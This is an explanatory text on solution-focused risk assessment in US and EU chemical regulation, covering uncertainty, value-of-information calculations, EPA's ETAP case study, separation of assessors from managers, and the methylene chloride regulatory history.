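The National Research Council committee referred readers to two worked examples to explain the danger of relying on single numbers. The examples show that a comparison can be more uncertain than either of the things compared, though they don't define the committee's two phrases.

The first example can describe a rule's benefits and costs. The benefit is probably 20, but there is a 10 percent chance that it is 10 and a 10 percent chance that it is 40. The cost is probably 15, with a 10 percent chance of 5 and a 10 percent chance of 45. The rule is worth adopting on average, since the expected benefit is 21 and the expected cost is 17. The most likely values also favour the rule, but they don't show the risk of a net loss. If the benefit and cost are independent, there is an 18 percent chance that the cost exceeds the benefit. The ratio of benefit to cost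 could range from 0.22 to 8.

In the second example, two risks have the same median of 10 and the same wide range of uncertainty. The matching medians don't show that the risks are equal, because there is a 5 percent chance that the first is at least 12.9 times as large as the second, and a 5 percent chance of the reverse. Assessors comparing the solvents perchloroethylene and n-propyl bromide could face the same problem. If their central estimates for the two were the same, they could say that they didn't know which was worse, but not that switching made no difference.

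Comparing two measures against the same hazard is often easier, because much of the uncertainty applies to both. In the original solvent case, a full ban removes more harm than a partial ban however harmful the solvent is. Costs usually depend on other things, such as what companies and consumers do, so including them in the comparison adds new uncertainty.

The EPA's perchloroethylene rule shows how this can leave a comparison unresolved. The agency estimated the costs it could quantify at $43.4 million a year. About $20 million of that was for cleaning live electrical equipment, and almost all of this depended on a guess that 5 percent of the solvent used for such work goes into confined spaces, where workers would need expensive respirators. Subtracting the total from the benefits the agency could price gives a range from a net loss of about $11 million a year to a net gain of about $41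 million. The committee held that analysts can say outright that benefits exceed costs only if virtually all the plausible results are positive. This range doesn't meet that test, so the case for the rule rests partly on preventing harms that the agency could not price, including nerve damage.

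## Deciding how much analysis is enough

The EPA could have tried to narrow its range for the perchloroethylene rule before deciding. With almost every assessment, officials must choose between acting on what they know and waiting while they pay for more analysis.

If assessors only have to produce a standalone estimate, they can always find another study that would improve it. The National Research Council committee observed that science has no natural end point. Scientists repeat each other's experiments, review each other's papers and look for statistical significance before they accept a conclusion, which helps keep false claims out of the scientific record. But people may keep drinking the solvent in the meantime, and an official who ends the debate to meet a deadline may be accused of making an "unscientific" decision.

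Assessors who are comparing options have reason to stop when nothing more they might learn would change which option is best, or when the change would gain less than the extra work costs. The committee noted that without a list of options, nobody can even attempt to calculate when that point is reached.

### What a finding is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before deciding. To calculate it, analysts first identify the best option given what they already know. For each possible finding, they work out which option they would then choose and how much better it would be than their original choice. This gain is zero if the finding wouldn't change their choice. They then multiply each gain by the probability of the finding and add up the results.

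In the solvent case, the probability *p* that the solvent harms people is 0.3, and the best option is the partial ban, with an expected net benefit of $20 million. Suppose a perfect study could reveal the truth immediately. There is a 30 percent chance that it would show the solvent to be harmful, in which case the regulator would choose the full ban, for a net benefit of $550 million. Otherwise the regulator would do nothing, for a net benefit of zero. The expected net benefit with the study is therefore 0.3 × $550 million + 0.7 × $0 = $165 million, which is $145 million more than without it. No research into whether this solvent harms people can be worth more than $145 million to this decision, so the regulator could turn down a $200 million research programme however well designed it was.

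Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a test gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whether or not the solvent is harmful. The chance of a correct positive result is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the chance of a false alarm is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. After a positive result, *p* is therefore 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.63. This is above the upper switching point of 0.545, so the regulator would choose the full ban. After a negative result, *p* is about 0.10, which is below the lower switching point of 0.25, so the regulator would do nothing.

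The full ban gains 550 if the positive result is correct and loses 400 if it is a false alarm. The expected net benefit with the test is therefore 0.24 × 550 − 0.14 × 400 = 76. That is 56 more than the regulator would get from adopting the partial ban now, so the test is worth 56 before subtracting its cost and the loss from waiting for the result.

The value falls quickly as the test becomes less accurate:

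| How often the test is right | *p* after a positive result | *p* after a negative result | Choice after positive / negative | Value of the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | Full ban / nothing | 145 |
| 80% | 0.63 | 0.10 | Full ban / nothing | 56 |
| 60% | 0.39 | 0.22 | Partial ban / nothing | 6 |
| 55% | 0.34 | 0.26 | Partial ban / partial ban | 0 |

The test that is right 55 percent of the time provides some evidence, but it can't move *p* outside the range from 0.25 to 0.545, where the partial ban is best. Excellent research can be worth nothing to the decision for the same reason. Suppose a laboratory could settle a long dispute about how rats break down the solvent. One answer, which has a 1 in 6 chance of being found, would raise *p* to 0.5, and the other would lower it to 0.26. Both values are still within that range, so the regulator would choose the partial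 ban either way.

The laboratory's result might still help toxicologists assess other chemicals, or move *p* past a switching point when combined with a second study. The National Research Council committee stressed that the value of information measures only how much a study would help with one decision, not its scientific merit.

The committee also suggested that dull research, such as a small survey of how many businesses still use a nearly obsolete technology, might help a regulator more than a large, well-designed scientific study. In the solvent case, suppose the partial ban is equally likely to remove 20 percent of the harm or 60 percent. The average is still 40 percent, so the partial ban is still the best option. But with an expected harm of 300, its net benefit is −40 if it removes 20 percent and 80 if it removes 60 percent. If a survey of workplaces could show which figure is right,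 the regulator would adopt the partial ban only if the figure were 60 percent, for an expected net benefit of 40. The survey would be worth 20, over three times as much as the toxicity test that is right 60 percent of the time.

### What waiting costs

Doctors use the word "iatrogenic" for harm that medical care causes, such as when a slow diagnosis lets a disease get worse. The National Research Council committee applied the idea to risk assessment. A slow assessment can prolong people's exposure to a hazard, or leave them worrying for years about a risk that turns out to be low. An agency that puts too much effort into one assessment may also neglect other risks. The committee therefore wanted risk managers to think of themselves as managing uncertainty and delay as well as the risk.

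The solvent case shows how delay can reverse a choice between studies. Suppose its costs and benefits build up evenly over 20 years, and the regulator does nothing while it waits for a result. If the test that is right 80 percent of the time takes one year, the regulator gets 19/20 of the expected 76, or about 72. If the perfect study takes 15 years, the regulator gets a quarter of 165, or about 41, so the quick test is the better choice. If the perfect study took 18 years, the regulator would get 16.5, which is less than the expected 20 from adopting the partial ban today without a study.

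The regulator might avoid some of this loss by adopting the partial ban while it waits. If it could drop or tighten the ban later at no extra cost, a longer wait would reduce the value of a study but never make it negative. A temporary ban works less well if companies have to buy expensive equipment to comply, because they can't get all that money back if the solvent proves harmless.

### Starting with a rough answer

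Assessors can save time with a tiered approach, starting with a simple analysis and doing a more demanding one only if the decision requires it. The National Research Council committee wanted planners to decide in advance how thoroughly to analyse uncertainty. Assessors might describe it in words, calculate a few scenarios or work out a full probability distribution.

The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) explains how to move from one level of analysis to the next. Assessors first make a rough estimate using a single value for each quantity. For example, they might assume that a 10 percent rise in pollution increases deaths of a certain kind by 1 percent. They then try other plausible values, such as 0.5 and 1.5 percent. If the decision stays the same and they have good reason to trust that range, they can stop. If the true range might be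 much wider, they may need to do more analysis. When several quantities are uncertain, trying other values also shows which quantities affect the result most and so deserve further study.

The right amount of analysis also depends on the stakes. The Institute of Medicine committee thought a complex analysis of uncertainty might be justified for a fatal disease but not for a minor complaint. It also advised considering how easily officials could reverse the decision.

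EPA scientists can spend a lot of time deciding whether a chemical is a "known" human carcinogen or only a "likely" one. Regulators often estimate and use the risk in the same way for both, so the 2009 National Research Council committee saw no reason to spend time on the distinction unless someone could explain why it mattered to the decision.

The second phase of the committee's procedure, the assessment itself, ends with a check on whether the result is useful. The criteria are that the assessment has the features the planners requested, gives enough information to distinguish among the options, and has had a satisfactory peer review, with a response to every comment.

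An assessment can be very uncertain and still show which option is best, as when toxicologists' estimates of *p* range from 0.3 to 0.5. Estimates of 0.2 and 0.3 favor different options, but the disagreement may not be worth settling, because doing nothing and the partial ban have almost the same expected net benefit when *p* is near 0.25. If both estimates are equally credible, finding out which is better supported would be worth only 10, while a perfect test of whether the solvent is harmful would be worth about 138. So when an assessment fails the check, assessors should also ask how much net benefit a wrong choice would lose before they go back to planning.

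### "Paralysis by analysis"

The National Research Council committee expected critics to say that its approach would make assessments even slower. Assessors would have to study several options instead of one problem, along with any new risks the options might create. Even then, they might be too uncertain to tell which option was best.

The committee called this an important concern, but replied that assessors would save time by looking only for information that distinguishes between the options, rather than trying to "get the number right". Any assessment of similar scope would need many of the most complex parts anyway, such as combining exposures from air, water and food. The committee thought that once assessors have built a model that can properly estimate the benefit of one option, adding another should take relatively little time. If the risks under different options are too uncertain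 to tell apart, officials either need more research or have to decide on other grounds.

The claim about adding options is most convincing when the options change the same quantity. Once the town's assessors have a model of how much solvent people drink, they can easily compare a filter that removes 80 percent with one that removes 90 percent. But they would need new evidence to assess switching to another source or advising people to buy bottled water, and to assess a ban on perchloroethylene, they may have to start again with the hazards of each substitute.

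Assessors can limit the extra work by applying the tiered approach to the list of options. They can make a rough estimate for each one, drop any that cost more and achieve less than another, and study the rest in detail. The committee didn't provide evidence that this would make assessments faster overall. Its argument is stronger for long assessments than for short ones, because a clear stopping point could save years on a long assessment.

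### When to do the full calculation

The National Research Council committee thought only a small proportion of decisions would suit a formal calculation of the value of information. For this calculation, analysts need prior probabilities, which are numerical estimates of how likely each possibility is before the new study. They also need to know how the official would respond to each result, which is hard to predict unless the official follows a clear decision rule. The mathematics can be difficult when a study is imperfect, as nearly all studies are. Few analysts or officials had experience with the method in 2009.

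The committee recommended the full calculation for decisions where the stakes are very high, the rules are clear, numerical data are plentiful and delay could cause serious harm. For most others, it suggested making the same argument in words, explaining how a finding would change the decision and improve the outcome without giving a probability for each step. For example, the town's consultant might say, "If new tests show that the solvent has reached the other source, the council will choose filters and avoid paying for a useless pipeline."

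The method remains uncommon in other fields too. The Society for Medical Decision Making said in an advertisement for a June 2026 course that health researchers had rarely used the method to set priorities or design studies. The reasons it gave included unfamiliarity, complicated computation and results that are hard to interpret.

The EPA has done one large calculation of this kind, following the 2009 committee's recommendation, according to its *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP*. *EPA Value of Information Report* (Devito, Harrill and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of testing a chemical that has no toxicity data. In the traditional method, researchers expose rodents to the chemical for two years and examine their organs, and the agency then prepares a full health assessment. In the new method, the EPA Transcriptomic Assessment Product (ETAP), researchers give rats the chemical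 for five days and measure gene activity in about a dozen tissues. Both methods estimate the daily dose that is unlikely to harm people.

Harrill (2024), in *The Scientific Underpinnings of the EPA Transcriptomic Assessment Product (ETAP)*, estimated that the traditional testing method takes eight years and costs about $4 million, while the new one takes less than a year and costs about $200,000. The new method leaves somewhat more uncertainty about the safe dose. To find out whether the time saved was worth the added uncertainty, the EPA team ran 360 scenarios with different levels of exposure, health costs, control costs and testing times. The exposed population ranged from 33 million to 330 million people, which helps explain the very large sums in the results.

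Half the scenarios involved an imaginary regulator who reduces exposure when the health savings exceed the cost of control. The other half involved one who acts when even a low estimate of the risk is above a fixed target. Both regulators had a clear decision rule, which the method requires.

These are the results for the first regulator in a scenario with medium exposure, in billions of dollars over 20 years:

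| Method | Value if results came immediately | Cost of delay | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five-day study | 112 | 11 | 101 |
| Two-year study | 143 | 169 | −26 |

The two-year study would be worth more if both results were available immediately, because it is more precise. But the harm people suffer during the eight-year wait outweighs what the regulator gains from the study. The tests cost too little to show in the table. In the high-exposure scenarios, both methods had a negative net benefit for this regulator, who would do better to reduce exposure immediately without testing.

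The five-day study was the best choice in 82 percent of the first regulator's scenarios, and no testing was best in the other 18 percent. For the second regulator, neither method was worthwhile in 7.2 percent of scenarios. In the remaining scenarios, the five-day study had the higher net benefit 89 percent of the time and the higher return per dollar of testing 99 percent of the time. But the traditional study had the higher net benefit for this regulator in the main low-exposure scenarios. In one of them, it was worth $3.2 billion, compared with $0.8 billion for the five-day study. The EPA formally adopted the new method in March 2024.

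A draft of the EPA's *Value of Information Case Study on the Human Health and Economic Trade-offs* (2023) acknowledges that the calculation leaves out one benefit of testing. If a regulator wasn't going to restrict a chemical anyway, the calculation assigns no value to stronger evidence that it is safe, though the people exposed to it might be glad to know.

Outside scientists reviewed the draft in July 2023. In the EPA Board of Scientific Counselors' *Report of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency Board of Scientific Counselors* (2024), they praised the team for counting the value of time, but warned against using the results to justify abandoning traditional assessments in other contexts. The results assume that nobody knows anything about a chemical's toxicity beforehand, and the traditional method might do better where some evidence exists. The reviewers also asked the team to better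 justify its assumption that the second regulator's action would cut exposure by 90 percent, since the reductions from actual EPA decisions vary widely. If the action cut exposure by less, both kinds of test would be worth less to that regulator.

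## Keeping the assessment honest when the options are known

To find a switching point, or to work out what a study is worth, assessors must know which options the regulator is considering. That knowledge could also help them cheat, or give their managers a reason to pressure them. In the solvent case, the regulator should do nothing if *p*, the probability of harm, is below 0.25. An assessor who believes that *p* is 0.3 but wants to spare the industry only has to write 0.24, and few reviewers would object to such a small difference. An assessor who didn't know the options would have to guess how far to lower the estimate.

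People can also bias the science without meaning to. The Red Book committee counted dozens of choices that the data do not settle, and an assessor who thinks a ban would be wasteful may find the answer that implies less harm slightly more convincing each time. Suppose an assessor makes three such choices, each of which lowers the estimated harm by a fifth and might seem reasonable to a reviewer. Together they cut the estimate from $1,000 million to $512 million. At *p* = 0.3, the partial ban then prevents an expected $61 million of harm at a cost of $100 million, so it no longer looks worthwhile.

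### The case for separation

Many regulators try to prevent this by keeping assessors and decision-makers apart. The Codex Alimentarius, the international code of food standards, calls for a "functional separation" of the two jobs to protect the scientific integrity of the assessment, avoid confusion about who does what, and reduce conflicts of interest.

*Product, not process!*, an essay on crop biotechnology and food safety, defends this rule in the form of a conversation. A sociologist argues that regulation can never be based completely on science, because a dose-response curve for a food additive doesn't determine where to set the safety limit. An epistemologist replies that the sociologist is confusing drawing the curve, which is technical work, with setting the limit, which is a policy decision. Supporters of separation can therefore accept that values matter in regulation. They want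 officials to apply those values openly when setting the limit, so that nobody hides them in the curve.

Even Codex lets risk managers influence how assessors handle gaps in the data, but they have to do it before the assessment starts. Codex tells managers to do this by setting a "risk assessment policy" after consulting the assessors and other interested parties.

Philosophers disagree about whether the technical half can be free of values. According to the "argument from inductive risk", a scientist who accepts a claim on incomplete evidence might be wrong, so the amount of evidence required depends on how bad the mistake would be. Wrongly clearing a solvent makes workers ill, while wrongly condemning it costs businesses money. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, rejects this argument as applied to risk assessment. He thinks it relies on a poor model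 of what assessors do, in which they test a default assumption by asking how probable the data would be if it were true. An assessor can report a 0.3 probability that a solvent is harmful, without accepting or rejecting that claim, and leave the regulator to weigh the two mistakes.

Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) replied in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that research involves unavoidable tradeoffs that no formal method can resolve. An assessor with one year and a fixed budget may have to choose between learning more about cancer and learning more about infertility before there is any probability to report. If this is right, assessors who don't know the options still make value judgments, but without knowing what depends on them. Not knowing the options does at least stop them from making those judgments in favour of a particular one.

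The Mercatus Center (2012), a think tank, complained that the distinction between assessment and management had become thoroughly blurred in US practice. It argued that policy choices hidden inside health risk assessments were biasing the benefit-cost analyses that agencies base on them. But this happened while the EPA still mostly assessed problems before considering remedies, so the complaint is at least as good a reason to publish the assessments' assumptions as to hide the policy options from assessors.

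### Europe's division of labour

The European Union built the separation into its institutions. In the 1990s, the crisis over mad cow disease damaged public trust in official food science, and a 2002 law created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). EFSA's scientists assess the risks of food, animal feed and pesticides. The European Commission can ask EFSA a question and set its terms, but it doesn't write the answer. The Commission then decides what to allow, usually after national governments have voted, and may consider factors other than the science.

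This arrangement has made it harder for politicians to present a policy choice as a scientific finding. EFSA repeatedly judged genetically modified crops to be as safe as conventional ones, but several governments didn't want farmers to grow them. In 2015 the EU changed its law so that governments could ban cultivation for reasons such as farm policy or land use, as long as those reasons didn't conflict with the official assessment of environmental risk. EFSA has also reached conclusions that companies disliked. In 2018 it found that most uses of three neonicotinoid insecticides posed a risk to bees, and the EU banned all their outdoor uses that year.

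Much of the criticism of EFSA has been about its relations with industry, which separating scientists from officials does not control. In 2012 the EU's Court of Auditors found that EFSA and three other agencies were not managing conflicts of interest adequately. In 2015 EFSA concluded that the weedkiller glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people, a few months after the World Health Organization's cancer agency called it "probably carcinogenic". Critics objected that EFSA had relied on unpublished studies paid for by manufacturers. More than a million people signed a petition calling for a ban and asking that regulators rely on published studies commissioned by public authorities. Under a 2019 law, EFSA must publish most of the studies that companies submit, and companies must register studies when they commission them, which makes it harder to hide unwelcome results.

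Another weakness of the glyphosate review is that EFSA judged whether glyphosate met the legal criteria for safety without comparing it with the other weedkillers, or the extra ploughing, that farmers might use instead. The same weakness in risk assessments led the National Research Council committee to propose starting from the options.

Nobody knows what EFSA's scientists would have concluded if they had worked inside the Commission, so the European record can't show that separation makes assessments more accurate. It better supports the narrower claim that people can see when officials depart from the scientists' advice.

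### Pressure on assessors who don't know the options

The National Research Council committee expected critics to say that its approach would break down the "firewall" between assessment and management. It replied that the firewall doesn't stop manipulation, because a manager who tells assessors nothing about the options can still order them to "make the risk look smaller (bigger)". The committee added that comparing options involves more people, which leaves less opportunity to manipulate the assessment in private.

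The first part of this reply shows that hiding the options isn't enough to keep an assessment honest, but hiding them can still help. Assessors who know only that their manager wants a smaller number might lower *p* from 0.3 to 0.27, which wouldn't change the decision, or to 0.05, which reviewers would question. If they know the options, they can aim for 0.24, which would change the decision and is less likely to be questioned.

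The committee offered the second part as its own impression and cited no evidence, but there is a good argument for it. In a standalone assessment, the difference between 0.3 and 0.24 looks trivial. Once the agency has published the options and their switching points, a rival toxicologist can see that the decision depends on whether *p* is above 0.25, and can check the evidence for that. So publishing the options makes distortions easier to catch as well as easier to commit. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether anyone outside the agency has the time and skill to check.

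Neither side has much data. The Red Book committee's survey of agencies was inconclusive about separation. On the other side, *An expanded conceptual framework for solution-focused management of chemical pollution*, a 2017 article on European waters, reported that few scientific publications had yet demonstrated the use or usefulness of the solution-focused approach in practical risk assessments. Researchers could test the effect directly by giving the same animal studies to two groups of assessors, telling only one group which options the agency was considering and which it preferred, and comparing the groups' estimates.

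Finkel's 2011 proposal for solution-focused risk assessment drew several replies in the same journal. *Solution-focused risk assessment*, a later article, cites three of them, by Davies, Hope and Omenn. Omenn had chaired the commission behind the six-stage cycle of 1997. Another reply, *Comments on Dr. Finkel's Paper on Solution Focused Risk Assessment (SFRA)* (2011), describes the proposal largely as a change in when assessors consider possible solutions. On that reading, Finkel was not asking assessors to take over the manager's job. But the timing also worries supporters of separation, because assessors who learn the options early make most of their judgments already knowing them.

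An agency could also hide the options from only some of its staff. The assessors who estimate exposure have to know about a planned filter, but the toxicologists can estimate the solvent's potency without knowing about it. Their manager could tell them which doses matter without mentioning filters or bans. But someone who knew the options would have to tell the toxicologists when to stop.

### Who writes the list

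Even a careful and honest assessment can lead to a poor decision if someone has biased the list of options. In the solvent case, the partial ban is the best option at both *p* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.5. If it isn't on the list, the regulator will do nothing at 0.3, because the full ban costs more than its expected benefit. At 0.5, the regulator will choose the full ban, which has an expected net benefit of $75 million, compared with $100 million for the partial ban. Opponents of regulation would therefore want to omit the partial ban at 0.3, supporters of a full ban would want to omit it at 0.5, and either group could do so without changing the science.

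Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues described this problem in 1980 in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a guide written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They argued that people accept options, which carry some risk along with other consequences, rather than risks alone. The most acceptable option therefore depends on which alternatives and consequences people consider. A nuclear power station may look acceptable compared with a coal plant and unacceptable compared with a programme to insulate houses, even though its risk is the same in both cases. So whoever defines the problem may settle the decision before any analysis begins, by choosing which alternatives and consequences to include.

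Adding an option can also bias the result. Perchlorate, a chemical used in rocket fuel, interferes with the thyroid gland's uptake of iodine. An EPA report from around 2010 concluded that giving people extra iodine might improve thyroid health more than controlling perchlorate emissions or cleaning up existing pollution. If so, iodine supplements belong on the list of options. But they would also shift the burden from the polluters to the people who drink the water, who would have to keep taking them. An assessment that counted only thyroid disease would leave out that shift, so the people who agree on the options also need to agree on which effects to compare.

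The National Research Council committee conceded that groups with less political power and information would find it harder to get their options considered, and would still be at a disadvantage in technical arguments. It argued that these inequalities affect any process in which governments, companies and communities debate costly decisions. It added that managers can already narrow the choice quietly by asking assessors to estimate the benefits of a single remedy the managers have picked. The committee preferred a public process that aims for a wide range of options.

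The committee attached conditions to this claim. Affected groups must take part throughout, and they need enough technical expertise, which the EPA could help them build. The agency must also respond in writing to every option that anyone suggests. US law already lets the public comment on proposed regulations, but the comments usually come after officials have settled on a proposal. The committee wanted earlier consultation, incentives for poorer and more heavily affected communities to take part, and attention to participants' conflicts of interest.

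It also expected residents to find a discussion of remedies easier to join than one about a chemical's potency. In the 1980s, the EPA held similar discussions at public meetings near an arsenic-emitting copper smelter close to Tacoma, Washington. Officials and residents discussed the risk and the cost of reducing the emissions. They reportedly moved towards a shared understanding of both, but low copper prices closed the smelter before they had finished. The meetings show that such a discussion is possible, but not that it leads to a better decision.

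Outsiders can struggle to influence a purely technical debate. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Beyond Democratization Of Risk Assessment* describes an outsider who re-analysed a pesticide assessment. The assessors had assumed that 5 percent of the chemical on a person's skin would enter the body, but the measured figure was above 70 percent. That would make the dose through the skin at least 14 times as large. A judge dismissed the criticism as "nitpicking". If the agency had been comparing options, its critics could also have proposed another way to control the pest, and the agency would have had to respond. The critics would still have needed evidence that their method worked, which is why the committee's condition about expertise matters.

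One of the committee's proposals could make the imbalance worse. *Toward Improved Risk-Based Decision-Making*, the chapter on putting the approach into practice in the National Research Council's 2009 report, recommended that the EPA set up an options-development team of senior officials from the regulatory programmes, the legal office, the research office and other parts of the agency. The team would state the problem, draw up the preliminary options and make sure that assessors considered risk-risk tradeoffs. The committee expected the list of options to change as the work went on, but everyone outside the agency would be reacting to a list that officials had written.

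### The safeguards, and how to tell when they fail

The committee named four safeguards for relations between assessors and managers: defined roles, published assumptions, records, and independent yearly review. It added written answers and time limits to protect the list of options and the schedule. The table gives examples of what an outside reviewer might notice if each one failed.

| Safeguard | What the agency should do | What failure would look like |
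| --- | --- | --- |
| Defined roles | State who proposes options, who estimates risks and who decides, and judge staff on how well they do their own job | A manager has edited a potency estimate, or nobody can say who chose an assumption |
| Published assumptions | Publish the assumptions and judgments behind both the assessment and the decision | An assessor has departed from a standard assumption without giving a reason, and the change moves the result past a switching point |
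| Records | Keep the rules, milestones and data for each important stage of the discussions between assessors and managers | A number changes after a meeting, and the minutes don't explain why |
| Independent yearly review | Submit selected decisions to outside reviewers, who publish their findings | The agency submits only uncontroversial decisions, or reviewers find the same fault every year |
| Written answer to every proposed option | Estimate the option's effects, or explain why another option is better | An option that residents proposed is missing from the final report, or the agency calls it "impractical" and gives no evidence |
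| Time limits on consultation | Set the dates in advance and keep to them | One company keeps winning extensions, or the period is so short that only groups with paid staff can respond |

Assessors and managers should keep talking to each other after their roles are defined. In *Discussion on the boundary of risk assessment and risk management* (2015), Jun Kanno, a toxicologist at Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences, considered whether one person can or should do both jobs. Kanno concluded that assessors and managers should share the work in close cooperation, and meet at a "round table" where they become aware of their own roles and their relations with everyone else, including the people they regulate. The National Research Council committee also wanted managers to learn how risk assessment works, and technical staff to learn about the other factors that shape decisions. A manager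 who understands a dose-response curve can ask better questions about it, but may also know which assumption to press assessors to change.

The committee didn't say who should select the decisions for the yearly review. If the agency does, it can send its easiest cases. Reviewers could instead pick some decisions at random and add those in which the best option won narrowly, since a small distortion could have changed the result. They could then replace the assessors' unusual assumptions with the standard ones and see whether the same option still came out best. To check for general faults, they could use *Key Elements for Judging the Quality of a Risk Assessment*, a short guide based on the reports of expert panels.

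Reviewers also need to check the cost estimates. If the industry persuades the regulator that the partial ban would cost $125 million instead of $100 million, no intervention becomes the best option at *p* = 0.3, without any interference with the toxicology. The committee therefore wanted the EPA to extend the strict peer review it uses for risk assessments to its analyses of costs, benefits and effects on communities. It thought reviewers who knew several disciplines would be especially valuable, because they could judge the risk and cost analyses together.

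The committee would let the agency reject an option with a short written explanation, without estimating its effects, if the option is "strictly dominated", meaning that another option is better in every respect that matters. Suppose the town can buy a filter that removes 80 percent of the solvent for $200 per household. If someone proposes a filter that removes 70 percent for $250 and has no other advantage, the council can dismiss it in a sentence. But the council would have to estimate the effects of a bottled-water scheme that prevents half the exposure for $60, because some residents might prefer the cheaper scheme.

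This rule gives weaker groups a right to a reply, but a company could exploit it by proposing hundreds of slightly different options to delay a decision. A closing date for proposals limits that tactic, and the council could answer similar proposals together. The council would also have to give residents enough time and help to prepare their own, because volunteers would find the closing date much harder to meet than a company with a legal department would.

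## How the approach has fared in US regulation

Methylene chloride strips paint, cleans metal and thins glue. It can also cause cancer, and its vapour has killed people who used it in closed rooms. US regulators were restricting it before the National Research Council committee proposed in 2009 that risk assessments start from the policy options, and they were still fighting over it in court in 2026. This long record makes it one of the best chemicals for seeing what the proposal changed.

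### A workplace limit and a new solvent

In 1997 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for methylene chloride in workplace air from 500 parts per million to 25, averaged over an eight-hour day. It also set a limit of 125 parts per million over any 15 minutes. OSHA estimated that a working lifetime at the new eight-hour limit would still cause cancer in more than 3 of every 1,000 workers, but it could not set a limit lower than employers could afford to meet.

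The agency left employers to decide how to comply. Some improved their ventilation, and others changed solvents, in some cases to 1-bromopropane (n-propyl bromide), which had no federal limit. In 2007 doctors described severe nerve damage in six workers who had glued foam cushions with an adhesive containing 1-bromopropane.

Those cases don't show that the 1997 rule did more harm than good, because it cut many other workers' exposure to a carcinogen. Toxicologists published most of the evidence on 1-bromopropane after 1997, so OSHA could not have predicted the number of injuries, but it could have asked for tests of the chemical before businesses switched to it.

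The 2009 committee used methylene chloride as a stylized example in Appendix F, alongside the power plant and the drinking-water system. The example covered both the workplace and the wider environment, which different agencies regulate. That division matters because a fan that protects workers may blow the vapour towards people living nearby.

The committee's question about function also leads to a different list of options from OSHA's, which generally sets one limit per substance for all industries. An analyst who asked what each business uses the solvent for would find that an aircraft hangar removes old paint with it and a furniture factory glues foam. The hangar might blast the paint off with plastic beads instead, and the factory might use a water-based glue. Comparing limits of 25 and 50 parts per million leaves out both options.

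### What the agencies adopted

The National Research Council committee believed the EPA could carry out its recommendations under existing law. It called early discussion of options a common-sense extension of what some EPA programmes already did. The agency's structure was a harder problem. Separate offices handle air, water and other parts of the environment under separate statutes, so no office naturally looks for a remedy outside its own field. The committee also worried that budget cuts had left the EPA short of staff for more demanding assessments.

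It therefore recommended demonstration projects, the options-development team of senior officials, a written policy committing the agency to the approach, and money to carry it out. It also suggested judging senior managers partly on how quickly and how well they applied the new principles. The team would have had to track whether drawing up options affected how officials used each assessment, which could have shown whether the approach worked. It is unclear whether the EPA ever set up the team or ran the demonstration projects.

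The EPA issued new guidance, its *Framework for Human Health Risk Assessment to Inform Decision Making* (2014). The framework kept the Red Book's four steps and added planning, scoping and problem formulation before them. It called for assessors and managers to plan together and to judge an assessment by whether it suits the decision it is for. This covered much of what the committee had asked for on design. However, the guidance emphasizes good planning more than the options themselves, and it doesn't bind the agency's programmes.

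A National Academies panel advising the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) followed the 2009 report more closely. *A Risk-Characterization Framework*, a chapter of the panel's 2011 report, sets out three steps. Officials first state which options they are considering and which health effects matter. Analysts then estimate those effects for every option and put them in one table. Finally, officials choose an option based on the table, costs and other relevant factors.

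The 2011 FDA panel said these steps matched the three phases of the 2009 procedure. Most of the 2009 report is about how to carry out the assessment, but the panel concentrated on describing the results, using the same measures of harm for every option so that officials could compare them. In its first case study, a vaccine appears to cause a side effect more often than expected, and the FDA must decide whether to withdraw it. The table has to cover the disease the vaccine prevents as well as the side effect, because withdrawing the vaccine would lead to more disease.

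The National Academies panel also explained why a list of the biggest risks can be a poor guide to action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that food from one factory makes 100 people ill each year and food from another makes 40 ill. Extra inspections would prevent only 5 illnesses at the first, where the contamination arrives in the raw ingredients, but 20 at the second, where the cause is poor cleaning. A ranking by risk would send the inspectors to the first factory, while the "risk-change" ranking the panel recommended in such cases would send them to the second. Ranking by risk alone works only if inspections are equally effective everywhere, which the panel thought was often untrue.

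The panel did not work through decisions about regulatory standards, although it thought its ideas could extend to them. The effect of a standard depends on how industry responds and how well the agency enforces it. OSHA's limit on methylene chloride was one such standard.

The Institute of Medicine committee also kept the three phases in its 2013 report. It recommended that the EPA examine uncertainty about technology and costs as carefully as uncertainty about health, and start planning for all three kinds of uncertainty during problem formulation. For methylene chloride, the EPA would ask at the start how sure anyone is that another paint stripper works, as well as how sure toxicologists are that the chemical causes cancer.

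For cases of "deep uncertainty", in which probabilities are of limited use, the same committee suggested describing several ways things could go badly and looking for options that would turn out acceptably in all of them. It also pointed out that the law determines which factors the EPA may consider. Some statutes allow the agency to consider only health, while others also allow it to consider the available technology or weigh costs against benefits. The national air-quality standards must be based only on health. The EPA usually estimates their costs anyway, but the Supreme Court made clear in 2001 that officials may not use those estimates to set the standards.

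### A law that puts the risk first

The main US law on industrial chemicals, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, originally required something close to a comparison of options. To restrict a chemical, the EPA had to choose the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection. In 1989, after ten years of work, the agency banned nearly all products containing asbestos. Two years later, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the ban.

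The judges objected that the EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing and had not properly studied the measures in between. They also faulted it for neglecting the dangers of substitutes, such as asbestos-free brakes that might stop cars less well. Both complaints are consistent with the 2009 committee's approach. But the agency made no comparable attempt to ban a chemical under that part of the law for more than two decades. A duty to compare options can block regulation if opponents can sue over every option the agency failed to study.

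Congress amended the Act in 2016, dropping the "least burdensome" test and dividing the work into stages. The EPA first picks chemicals to examine, then evaluates whether each one presents an "unreasonable risk" under its "conditions of use", meaning the ways people make, use and dispose of it. It must decide this without considering costs or other factors unrelated to risk, as EPA's *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Amended Toxic Substances Control Act* (2017) and *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) both confirm.

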